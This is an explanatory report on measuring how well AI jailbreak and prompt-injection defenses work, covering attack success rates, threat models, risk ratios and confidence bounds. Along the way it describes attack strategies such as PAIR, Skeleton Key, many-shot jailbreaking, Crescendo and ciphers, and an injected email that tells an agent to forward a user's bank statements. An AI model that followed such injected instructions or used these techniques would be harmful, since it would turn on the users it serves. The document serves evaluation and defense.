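# How to Report the Effectiveness of AI Defenses When Failures Are Rare and Attackers Adapt

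## What does an attack success rate measure?

The attack success rate (ASR) of an AI system is the share of attacks on it that succeed in a test. Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish the rate to show how well their models resist misuse. Researchers use it to compare attacks and defenses. The rate depends as much on the test as on the model, and changing only the test can move it from under 3% to over 90%.

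### Attacks, safeguards and the documents that report them

A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. For example, a user who is refused a phishing page might ask for it again as part of a story. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent (a model that can open web pages, run code or send mail) reads while working for the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize an inbox in which one message contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The injection succeeds if the agent forwards them.

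A tester can often check directly whether the agent sent the email. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that jailbreaks are harder to score because "harmful" text has no formal definition. A person or another model, called the grader, therefore has to judge each reply.

A safeguard is any measure that blocks attacks, and developers usually stack several. They train the model to refuse, and they run classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, on user messages and model responses. With agents, they can also check each action before it takes effect, for instance by asking the user to confirm a payment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its stack as trained refusals, classifiers and detection after the fact. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer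 queries on some topics instead of Fable, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic offers the same underlying model to vetted organizations as Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer versions. An attack can therefore fail against Fable and succeed against Mythos even though the two have the same parameters.

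Developers report their tests in a system card, a document published with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, covers seven areas from cybersecurity to prompt injection, and states which of the two versions each evaluation used. A safety case goes further by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For a shopping agent, the top claim might be that no injected instruction can cost a customer more than $100, supported by claims about spending limits, filters and refunds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a somewhat similar form, though it is mainly about models that misbehave on their own rather than attackers. Its argument about that threat rests on eight numbered claims, including that the threat modeling is sufficient.

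### Five things to fix before the number exists

Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the number that comes out of a sample, from the quantity that the estimate is supposed to approximate. A reported ASR is an estimate. The quantity behind it exists only once the testers have fixed five things:

- the attacker, including what the attacker knows and can access
- the set of goals, meaning the forbidden things the attacker tries to obtain
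- the budget, in attempts, time or money
- the configuration of the system: model version, safeguards, standing instructions and the settings that control how random its replies are
- the criterion of success

Security specialists call the attacker, the goals and the budget together a threat model. It states who attacks, what they want, what they know and can access, and how large their budget is. Once the threat model, the configuration and the criterion are fixed, the ASR estimates the probability that an attacker who is given a random goal from the set, and uses the budget against that configuration, produces an outcome that meets the criterion.

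A hypothetical example shows how the ASR depends on the test. A developer adds a filter to a chatbot and collects 200 forbidden requests. The developer wraps each request in a jailbreak template copied from the internet, sends it once to the public version of the chatbot, and asks trained reviewers whether the reply would really help someone do the forbidden thing. Four replies would, so the ASR is 2%. Each row of the table below changes one element of this test but not the filter's design.

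| What changes | The new test | Successes out of 200 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Copied templates, one attempt per request | 4 | 2% |
| Attacker | A specialist who knows how the filter works writes the attempts | 60 | 30% |
| Goals | Questions that merely touch on a forbidden topic, which the chatbot answers freely, replace 50 of the requests | 53 | 26.5% |
| Budget | Ten attempts per request, and one success is enough | 37 | 18.5% |
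| Configuration | The version for vetted customers, with the filter off | 44 | 22% |
| Criterion | Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counts | 70 | 35% |

The budget row assumes that each request has a 2% chance of succeeding on every independent try, which gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, though real requests vary in difficulty. Every figure in the last column is correct, so a developer who published the 2% and a critic who published the 35% would both be right, even though they would seem to contradict each other.

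Published results vary just as much. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one encoding-based jailbreak against Mistral-7B, a small open model, in 36 settings. The attack succeeded on 81% of 100 requests in the best setting and 16% on average across settings, and every request succeeded in at least one setting. Anyone quoting a single success rate for this attack has to say whether the attacker uses a typical setting, knows the best one, or tries all 36.

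VentureBeat drew a similar contrast for prompt injection from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. In a graphical interface, with the model's extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

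The criterion for success can affect the rate more than anything else. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% when measured by a check for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when measured by a model that looked for specific, convincing answers. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English.

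News reports often leave some of the five unstated. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocks a jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known technique, the one that had prompted US export controls on the models, and doesn't measure how often an attacker who can try others would succeed. SecurityWeek covered a dispute over whether a researcher had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had come from a different model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. These replies concern the configuration and the criterion, respectively, so the two sides could agree on what the transcripts say and still disagree about whether an attack had succeeded.

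### When two rates can be compared

Most people who read an ASR want to compare it with another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such comparisons do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. The Microsoft group uses methods from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy or intelligence.

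They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. Saying that the new treatment is better extends the result to other patients and assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to care about, rather than side effects or cost. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old, adding patients would not have fixed the comparison, because a larger sample reduces random error but does not correct the mismatch in time periods.

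From this they derive two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the two underlying quantities bears on the claim. Measurement validity requires that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately. In practice, testers estimate the quantities using a finite list of requests in place of all the goals that matter and a fallible grader in place of a perfect criterion.

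A comparison can be invalid even when both sides go through the same procedure. If a developer has trained the newer of two models on the test questions, giving both models the same test produces a misleading comparison. The procedures also don't always need to be identical. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, with the same definition of toxic speech for both.

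Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that samples a model's replies under many settings. Its reported success rate against Llama 2 13B Chat was 89%, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an older attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. But the new attack sampled 392 replies per request, eight from each of 49 settings, while the older one sampled only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 replies, so the gap may reflect little more than the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 strings the older attack generated during its search.

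The Microsoft group also measured how often repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness set high, and found at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored under 60%, also with about 50 tries. That study's "no jailbreak" baseline had only one try. The two teams used different graders, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, as the Microsoft group acknowledges. Still, the result leaves it unclear how much the jailbreak methods added beyond repetition.

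Chouldechova and colleagues use the same 160 requests as their example of invalid measurement. One of the supposedly harmful requests was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?" They judged that complying with one of the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category on two OpenAI models and treated them as a failure of OpenAI's prohibition. More likely, the models were answering questions they had no reason to refuse.

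A grader can also distort a comparison between two systems when it is equally accurate on both. In one constructed case, two systems each fail on 50% of requests and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%. On the first system it flags false failures more often than it misses real ones, and on the second it does the reverse.

These criticisms do not apply to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, when the aim is to find examples. One verified success proves that a weakness exists, whatever the rate. An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, 2024), concluded that these rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems, while the later paper explains when they can be. The later paper's logic is hard to fault, but its claim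 about how often comparisons fail is less certain because it rests on prominent examples rather than a count of the literature.

### What an imperfect comparison is good for

For a developer who has to choose between two filters this week, a flawed comparison may still be better than a guess. This is a good argument when the same testers run both systems through the same requests, with the same budget and grader, and the developer is choosing between those two systems for use under similar conditions. OpenAI reports that in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Grader error alone could produce a gap of more than 30 points only if the grader treated the two models very differently. The comparison is therefore good enough for deciding which of the two to deploy against attacks like those.

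It can also be good enough when the known flaw works against the conclusion. If one filter faced a hundred attempts per request and still let fewer requests through than one that faced only ten, the unequal budgets strengthen the case for the first filter.

However, rankings can change with the budget each attack is allowed. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for a method that uses a fictional scenario, but the rewriting method was allowed up to 25 replies per request and the fictional-scenario method only one. When the researchers limited both to five replies, which also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting method could run, its success rate fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario method's rose to 66%. A developer also can't tell from a ranking alone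 whether the better system is safe enough to release.

The attempt-level rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. For example, if there are ten attempts at each of 20 scenarios, and six attempts succeed across two scenarios, the attempt-level rate is 3% (6 of 200) and the scenario-level rate is 10% (2 of 20). Papers often call the scenario-level rate just the "attack success rate", which sounds like the attempt-level rate.

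A static attack set is a collection of attacks that does not change in response to the defense. An adaptive attacker designs or revises attacks against the specific defense, using what earlier attempts revealed, and often achieves a much higher success rate. In-distribution attacks are of the kinds the developer used to build or tune the defense, and out-of-distribution attacks are of any other kind. For a filter trained on English role-play, a request in Zulu is out-of-distribution.

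The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a defense blocks. Any report of an ASR should include it because, as Rando and colleagues note, a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Developers report on benign refusals in different ways. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this figure includes sessions in which they triggered correctly, so it is not a benign refusal rate.

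### Few failures, and attackers who choose

The first of two difficulties is that a good defense leaves few failures to count. The 2% in the invented example rested on four replies, and it would have been 1% if the reviewers had judged two of them differently. When the count is zero, it is even harder to tell from the data how large the remaining risk is. OpenAI acknowledged a related limit when it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. Referring to tests of the model's own conduct rather than of attacks, it wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

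Attackers also do not sample at random. An attack success rate describes what happens when someone draws attacks from a pool, but an attacker searches for something that works and then reuses it. A technique that makes up one in a thousand test cases can therefore make up all of that person's attacks on a deployed system. Rando and colleagues describe this as the gap between average-case and worst-case security. They wrote in 2025 that newer models may well be improving on the average case, but that they saw almost no progress on the worst case.

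## Does cutting successful attacks 240-fold make a system safe?

A developer who adds a safeguard can test the system with and without it and report how the attack success rate changed. Developers often give the change as a multiple, such as a 10-fold or 240-fold reduction in successful attacks. But users live with the risk that remains, and the multiple alone doesn't show how large that risk is.

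### Four ways to describe one change

Let p₀ be the ASR without the safeguard and p₁ the ASR with it, in otherwise identical tests. Statisticians use several figures to describe the change:

- The risk ratio is p₁ ÷ p₀.
- The relative reduction is 1 − (p₁ ÷ p₀), as a percentage. The same information can appear as a multiple, p₀ ÷ p₁, as in "a 10-fold reduction".
- The absolute difference is p₀ − p₁, in percentage points.
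- The residual risk is p₁ itself, or N × p₁ successes if attackers make N attempts.

Two invented safeguards show how far these can diverge.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without and with it | 50% and 5% | 0.1% and 0.01% |
| Risk ratio | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relative reduction | 90%, or 10-fold | 90%, or 10-fold |
| Absolute difference | 45 points | 0.09 points |
| Successes left in 10,000 attacks | 500 | 1 |

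Both developers could advertise a 10-fold reduction, but an attacker would still need only about 20 attempts to get past safeguard A, compared with about 10,000 for safeguard B. B's system was already hard to break without the safeguard.

### The Rapid Response study

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) reported the 240-fold reduction for a defense that learns from attacks as they appear. Because no one had built a model that resists every jailbreak, they proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind.

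Their defense starts when the developer spots one successful jailbreak. A language model then writes imitations of it that ask for other forbidden things, up to 1,000 for each attack strategy. The developer uses these and an equal number of harmless requests to retrain the classifier that screens users' messages. The team also tried four other ways of using the imitations, such as generating text-matching rules from them, but retraining the classifier worked best.

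The evaluation tested the defense against six published attack strategies. The in-distribution test used the same version of each strategy that the developer had seen, and the out-of-distribution test used a modified version.

| Strategy | How it works | Out-of-distribution variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites the request until the target complies | Also translates or misspells words |
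| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a task, such as completing code or a table | Uses a different task |
| Skeleton Key | The user asks for a warning label on harmful answers instead of a refusal | Adds a second instruction of this kind |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Has more examples |
| Crescendo | An attacking model steers a conversation toward the forbidden topic | Encodes the user's messages |
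| Cipher | The request is in a simple code | Uses a different code |

These variants are modest changes to known strategies, so the out-of-distribution result doesn't cover an attacker with a new idea. In each test, the researchers ran every strategy on 100 forbidden requests held out of the training examples. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind the same classifier, and another language model graded the results. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, so they dropped that pairing, which left 17 combinations of strategy and model.

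After the classifier had learned from one example of each strategy, the ASR fell more than 240-fold in the in-distribution test and more than 15-fold in the out-of-distribution test. Peng and colleagues also reported these results as reductions of 99.6% and 93.6%. The percentages look similar, but the share of the original ASR that remains is 16 times as large in the out-of-distribution test (6.4%, against 0.4%). A 99.6% reduction means that the ASR fell to 0.4% of its earlier value, not that only 0.4% of attacks get through.

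The paper's charts show the absolute rates, and its appendix breaks them down by model and strategy, but the text includes only one pair. Averaged over both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded against the classifier retrained without imitations, and about 1.3% succeeded against the one retrained with all of them.

The 1.3% is enough to estimate the missing rates. If the two tests count equally, their rates with the defense in place add up to 2.6%. A 240-fold reduction leaves at most 0.4%, even if every attack had worked beforehand, so the out-of-distribution rate must be between 2.2% and 2.6%. The defense cut that rate by 93.6%, or 15.6-fold, so without the defense it was 34% to 41%. If it was 38% in both tests, the defense lowered it to about 0.16% for familiar attacks and 2.4% for the variants. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded averages over three models.

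On these estimates, someone who modified a known jailbreak would still succeed about once in 42 attempts. Over both tests together, the success rate would fall about 29-fold, from 38% to 1.3%. Averaging the two tests' separate reductions gives 128-fold, which is far too high.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT without inappropriate content. The team had set the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. However, the harmless requests used for retraining also came from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues think partly explains the result. Harmless questions close to forbidden topics, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, would have been a harder test.

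The 240-fold figure also excludes everything an attacker obtains before the developer notices the jailbreak and retrains the classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that their approach may not be enough on its own when a single response can cause substantial harm. *Rapid Poison* reports that Anthropic has since used the approach in its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of protections. It also describes how attackers can use prompt injection to plant examples in the classifier's training data, so that the classifier blocks harmless requests or misses jailbreaks.

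### Ratios that rest on a handful of successes

The in-distribution test contained about 1,700 attacks (100 for each of the 17 combinations). After a 240-fold reduction, at most seven of them could still succeed, or only about three if 38% had succeeded before. Going from 650 successes to three is a 217-fold reduction. If the grader had judged one more reply harmless, the reduction would have been 325-fold, and if it had judged one more harmful, about 163-fold.

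A confidence interval shows how much a ratio could vary by chance. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, a security company, made 2,800 prompt injection attempts on agents operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports that 2.50% of them (70 attempts) succeeded against Fable 5 and two succeeded against Fable 5.1. This 35-fold reduction is between models, but the arithmetic is the same for a safeguard.

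If *a* of *n* attacks succeed before the change and *b* of *m* after it, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*).

Here the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/70 − 1/2,800 + 1/2 − 1/2,800), or about 0.72. Multiplying it by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 4.1. Dividing and multiplying 35 by this factor gives a 95% interval from about 9-fold to 143-fold. Nearly all the width comes from the term 1/2, which represents the two remaining successes, so having made thousands of attempts barely narrows the interval.

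The absolute difference is much less uncertain, at 2.4 percentage points with an interval from 1.8 to 3.0. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the formulas treat the attempts as independent, but each scenario had 200 attempts.

Five attempts succeeded against another model, Claude Opus 5, in the same test, so Fable 5.1 appears 2.5 times as robust. The interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 13, so Fable 5.1 could also be the weaker of the two. Anthropic rightly called the difference indistinguishable from noise. If no attack had succeeded against Fable 5.1, the calculated reduction would have been infinite.

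### What medicine learned about relative figures

Medical researchers have studied for decades how relative figures affect decisions. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) gives a well-known example. Many people have heard that mammography screening reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%. In absolute terms, the risk falls from about four in 1,000 women to three.

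Doctors are also susceptible to this effect. In an experiment from *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old patient and decided whether to take a drug. 68% accepted it when they read that it would halve their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, but only 18% did when the same benefit was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of relative figures, because the second wording also replaced the risk of dying with the chance of surviving.

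*What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study that found a similar pattern in people with high blood pressure. They rarely refused treatment when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction in risk, but 23% refused when they saw the absolute reduction, and 56% refused when they saw the probability that they personally would benefit.

The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current version of a checklist that medical journals use for reports of randomized trials, addresses this problem. For each main outcome, a trial report should give the number of participants and the result in each group, and the effect size with a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. If the outcome either happens or doesn't, as with death or a successful attack, the report should give both the absolute and the relative effect.

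*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, which extends the checklist to another kind of trial, explains why both relative and absolute effects are necessary. Relative effects tend to vary less between groups with different starting risks, so they are easier to apply to new populations. But when the outcome is rare, a relative effect alone can make a treatment look more important than it is. Successful attacks on a well-defended system are rare, so this warning applies to most figures developers would like to publish.

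Many trials don't follow the rule. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that only 8% of the trial reports under review gave both effects with confidence intervals. The reviewers suggest either enforcing the rule more strictly or loosening it, since the event rate in each group plus one of the two effects can arguably convey the full picture. This is reasonable, and the looser rule would suit AI developers well. Readers who know that 70 of 2,800 attacks succeeded before and two of 2,800 after can work out the other figures, but they can't recover either rate from the 35-fold reduction alone.

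### One million requests

The two rates still leave out how common attacks are and how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks. Natural frequencies, which are plain counts of cases in a stated population, are a good way to show everything together. According to *Communicating study results to our patients*, when Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave physicians a clinical problem, only one of 24 answered correctly with the statistics given as probabilities, compared with 16 of 24 with natural frequencies. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, ran a randomized trial of ways to present the benefits of cholesterol-lowering drugs and also concluded that natural frequencies were probably the best choice.

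The table below applies this format to an invented filter. The filter cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 40% to 2.5%, a 16-fold reduction that is close to the estimates for the Rapid Response variants. It also refuses an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, the increase that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for a different defense. The two columns differ only in how common attacks are.

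| Out of one million requests | 1 in 100 is an attack | 1 in 5,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 200 |
| Attacks that would succeed without the filter | 4,000 | 80 |
| Successful attacks the filter stops | 3,750 | 75 |
| Attacks the filter misses | 250 | 5 |
| Harmless requests | 990,000 | 999,800 |
| Harmless requests the filter refuses | 3,762 | 3,799 |
| Harmless refusals per attack stopped | 1 | 51 |

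The filter refuses about one harmless request for each attack it stops when attacks are common, but 51 when they are rare, even though its 16-fold reduction and its benign refusal rate are the same in both cases.

A filter that cut successful attacks 240-fold with the same benign refusal rate would miss about 17 attacks in the first column and, on average, a third of an attack in the second. Whether this improvement matters depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Five insulting poems per million requests would hardly justify more work on the filter. But at that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would let through 500 attacks a day. If even a few of them gave real help with a weapon, the developer could not call the system safe.

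### When the ratio is the right figure

A ratio is useful for estimating how much a safeguard increases the effort an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so cutting p 240-fold multiplies that number by 240. At the estimated Rapid Response rates, the average would rise from fewer than three attempts to about 630. At two minutes per attempt, the attacker would need 21 hours instead of about five minutes.

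Mrinank Sharma, one of the Rapid Response researchers, described the goal of a later defense in similar terms in MIT Technology Review's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025): "If the amount of effort is high enough, that deters a lot of people." How much effort an attack takes depends on both the ratio and the effort it took before the defense. Twenty-one hours would put off a curious teenager but not a group that can automate the attempts. If the jailbreak also works on other requests, the attacker has to find it only once.

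The other good use of a ratio is to predict a safeguard's effect in a new setting. This works only if the ratio is about the same in both settings, as it often is in medicine. The ratio differed between two of Anthropic's tests of its prompt injection probes, which flag suspicious instructions in the material an agent reads. With Fable 5, the probes cut the attempt-level success rate from 9.70% to 2.42% in a coding test, a 4-fold reduction. In a test where agents operated a computer through its screen, they cut it from 2.50% to 1.93%, a 1.3-fold reduction. A developer who applied the coding ratio to the second test would have predicted only about a third of the successful attacks that occurred. The ratio can also change when the attacker gets stronger.

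### Multiplying the reductions of several layers

Suppose that each of two filters lets through one attack in 100. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that together they let through one in 10,000. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last factor equals the second filter's ordinary miss rate only if the two filters' failures are independent. If the first filter misses 100 of 10,000 attacks, and all 100 are in a language that neither filter handles well, the second filter may miss them all too and add no protection. Attackers make such shared failures more likely because they look for inputs that get past the whole system. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) broke a layered pipeline against which existing attacks had a 0% success rate.

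Anthropic uses two layers against prompt injection in some of its products, the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It argues that "an attack would have to defeat both independently to succeed". An attack does have to get past both layers, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent. Only a test of the two layers together can show how often both fail.

Adding a layer can even make a system easier to attack. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for requests related to hacking and reroutes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the September 2026 test of prompt injection against coding agents, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With a stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and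 the overall attack success rate was 56.87%. Again, no attack succeeded on any of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Multiplying would have given a badly wrong answer here because it assumes each layer can only remove successful attacks, and this classifier changed which model the attacks reached. The classifier is meant to stop users from getting help with hacking, and it may do that well, but in this test it exposed users to more prompt injection. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its more robust models to the rerouting. The original attacker had a success rate of 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5, which rerouted nothing.

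These results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune without the classifier. It directly answered only the requests that the classifier rated least like hacking. Those requests may have contained weaker attacks, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of the others.

Rerouting doesn't always do harm, either. On a benchmark of attacks from public competitions, one of 1,653 rerouted attempts succeeded, compared with four of 5,471 direct ones, so the rates were about the same. With agents that browse the web, however, Anthropic found that the 16% of attempts with rerouting accounted for 21 of the 29 successes when the probes were off, which means about 12% of attempts succeeded with rerouting and 1% without it. Anthropic could see these differences because it ran its prompt injection tests with rerouting on, as it is for users, and recorded which model answered.

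## What does it show when no attack succeeds in n attempts?

Anthropic counted no successful attacks among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A count of zero rules out high success rates, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If one attack in 10,000 works, a test of 2,826 attempts still has a 75% chance of producing no successes. Such a test can give an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level.

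### The rule of three

Let p be the true success rate. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher than that, all 300 attempts would fail less than one time in 20.

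Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The approximation is good even for small samples, giving 15% for 20 attempts when the exact bound is 14%.

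*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole gallbladder and appendix operations. No patient in any series had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients in the series. Likewise, if a system card reports "0%" without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how high the true attack success rate could be.

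As with any confidence interval, the 95% refers to how often the method gives a correct bound, not to this system. A 95% probability that this system's rate is below the bound would require a starting belief about the rate, which Bayesian methods include.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The 0.99% is a one-sided bound, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the high side. Statistical software usually produces two-sided 95% intervals, which allow 2.5% on each side. With zero successes, the lower end is 0% and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The GraphPad software manual page *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* notes that such an interval really gives 97.5% confidence.

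If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 1.22%, so a developer can claim a rate "below 1% with 95% confidence" only by using the one-sided bound. That bound suits a safety claim because the concern is that the success rate might be too high, but the developer must state which bound it used.

### What the bound assumes

The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. Two hundred variations on one attack in one scenario tend to fail together, so they count as fewer than 200 independent attempts, and the real upper bound on p is higher than the formula gives.

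The formula also uses a single rate for all attempts. Requests differ in difficulty, so in a mixed set p is the average rate. The bound still holds for that average, but the average can hide a serious weakness. If 299 requests never work and one works half of the time, the average is 0.17%, and half of all tests that try each request once will find nothing. An attacker who discovers the weak request will succeed on about half of their tries. The rate must also stay the same over time. A developer who retrains a classifier after the test has a different system, whose rate nobody has measured.

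The hardest assumption to meet is that the attempts are a random sample of the attacks the claim covers. Security testers can rarely draw such a sample. Anthropic based its harmful election prompts on patterns it had seen in real use, which makes them relevant, but it couldn't draw them at random from the requests people will send next year. A bound calculated from these prompts therefore applies only to similar attacks.

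### Why the usual margin of error fails

Most error bars on test scores come from a different formula. The normal-approximation interval, or Wald interval, takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. It estimates variation from the observed results, which don't vary when every attack fails. In that case p̂ is zero, so the expression under the root is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. With one to three successes in at least 14 attempts, the lower end of the interval is below 0%, which is impossible for a success rate.

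Statisticians have long known about these problems. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found that the interval's coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is chaotic. They concluded that common textbook rules about when the interval is safe "cannot be trusted".

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, made the same argument about tests of language models. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true rates and between 3 and 100 questions per set. With 100 questions, Wald intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some of the intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

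The 92.5% coverage is an average over true rates that Bowyer and colleagues drew evenly from 0% to 100%. Coverage can be much lower for a well-defended system, whose true rate is close to 0%. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 attempts will find no success and produce an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate, so coverage is only about 63%.

Bowyer and colleagues advise in their paper's title against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. When the success rate is near zero, whether the approximation works depends more on the number of successes than on the number of attempts. A Wald interval for the two successes in 2,800 attempts on computer-use agents would still extend below zero. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute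 and no worse in large samples, which leaves little reason to keep using the approximation.

### One failure in 300, or none

The Fable 5.1 card contains both faults in one table. Anthropic sent 300 harmful election-related requests to several models and reported the share of harmless responses. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Mythos 5.1 scored "99.67% (± 0.66%)", a range that ends at 100.33%. Four other models, including Mythos 5, scored "100%" with no margin of error.

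A score of 99.67% corresponds to one harmful response in 300. The Wald formula gives ±0.65 points for that count, so Anthropic probably used it or a close relative. There are three common alternatives:

- The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't collapse at zero.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is often wider than it needs to be.
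- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

The table below gives two-sided 95% intervals for the rate of harmful responses.

| Method | No failures in 300 | One failure in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.32% to 0.99% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.06% to 1.86% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
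| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.22% | 0.08% to 1.84% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 0.83% | 0.04% to 1.55% |

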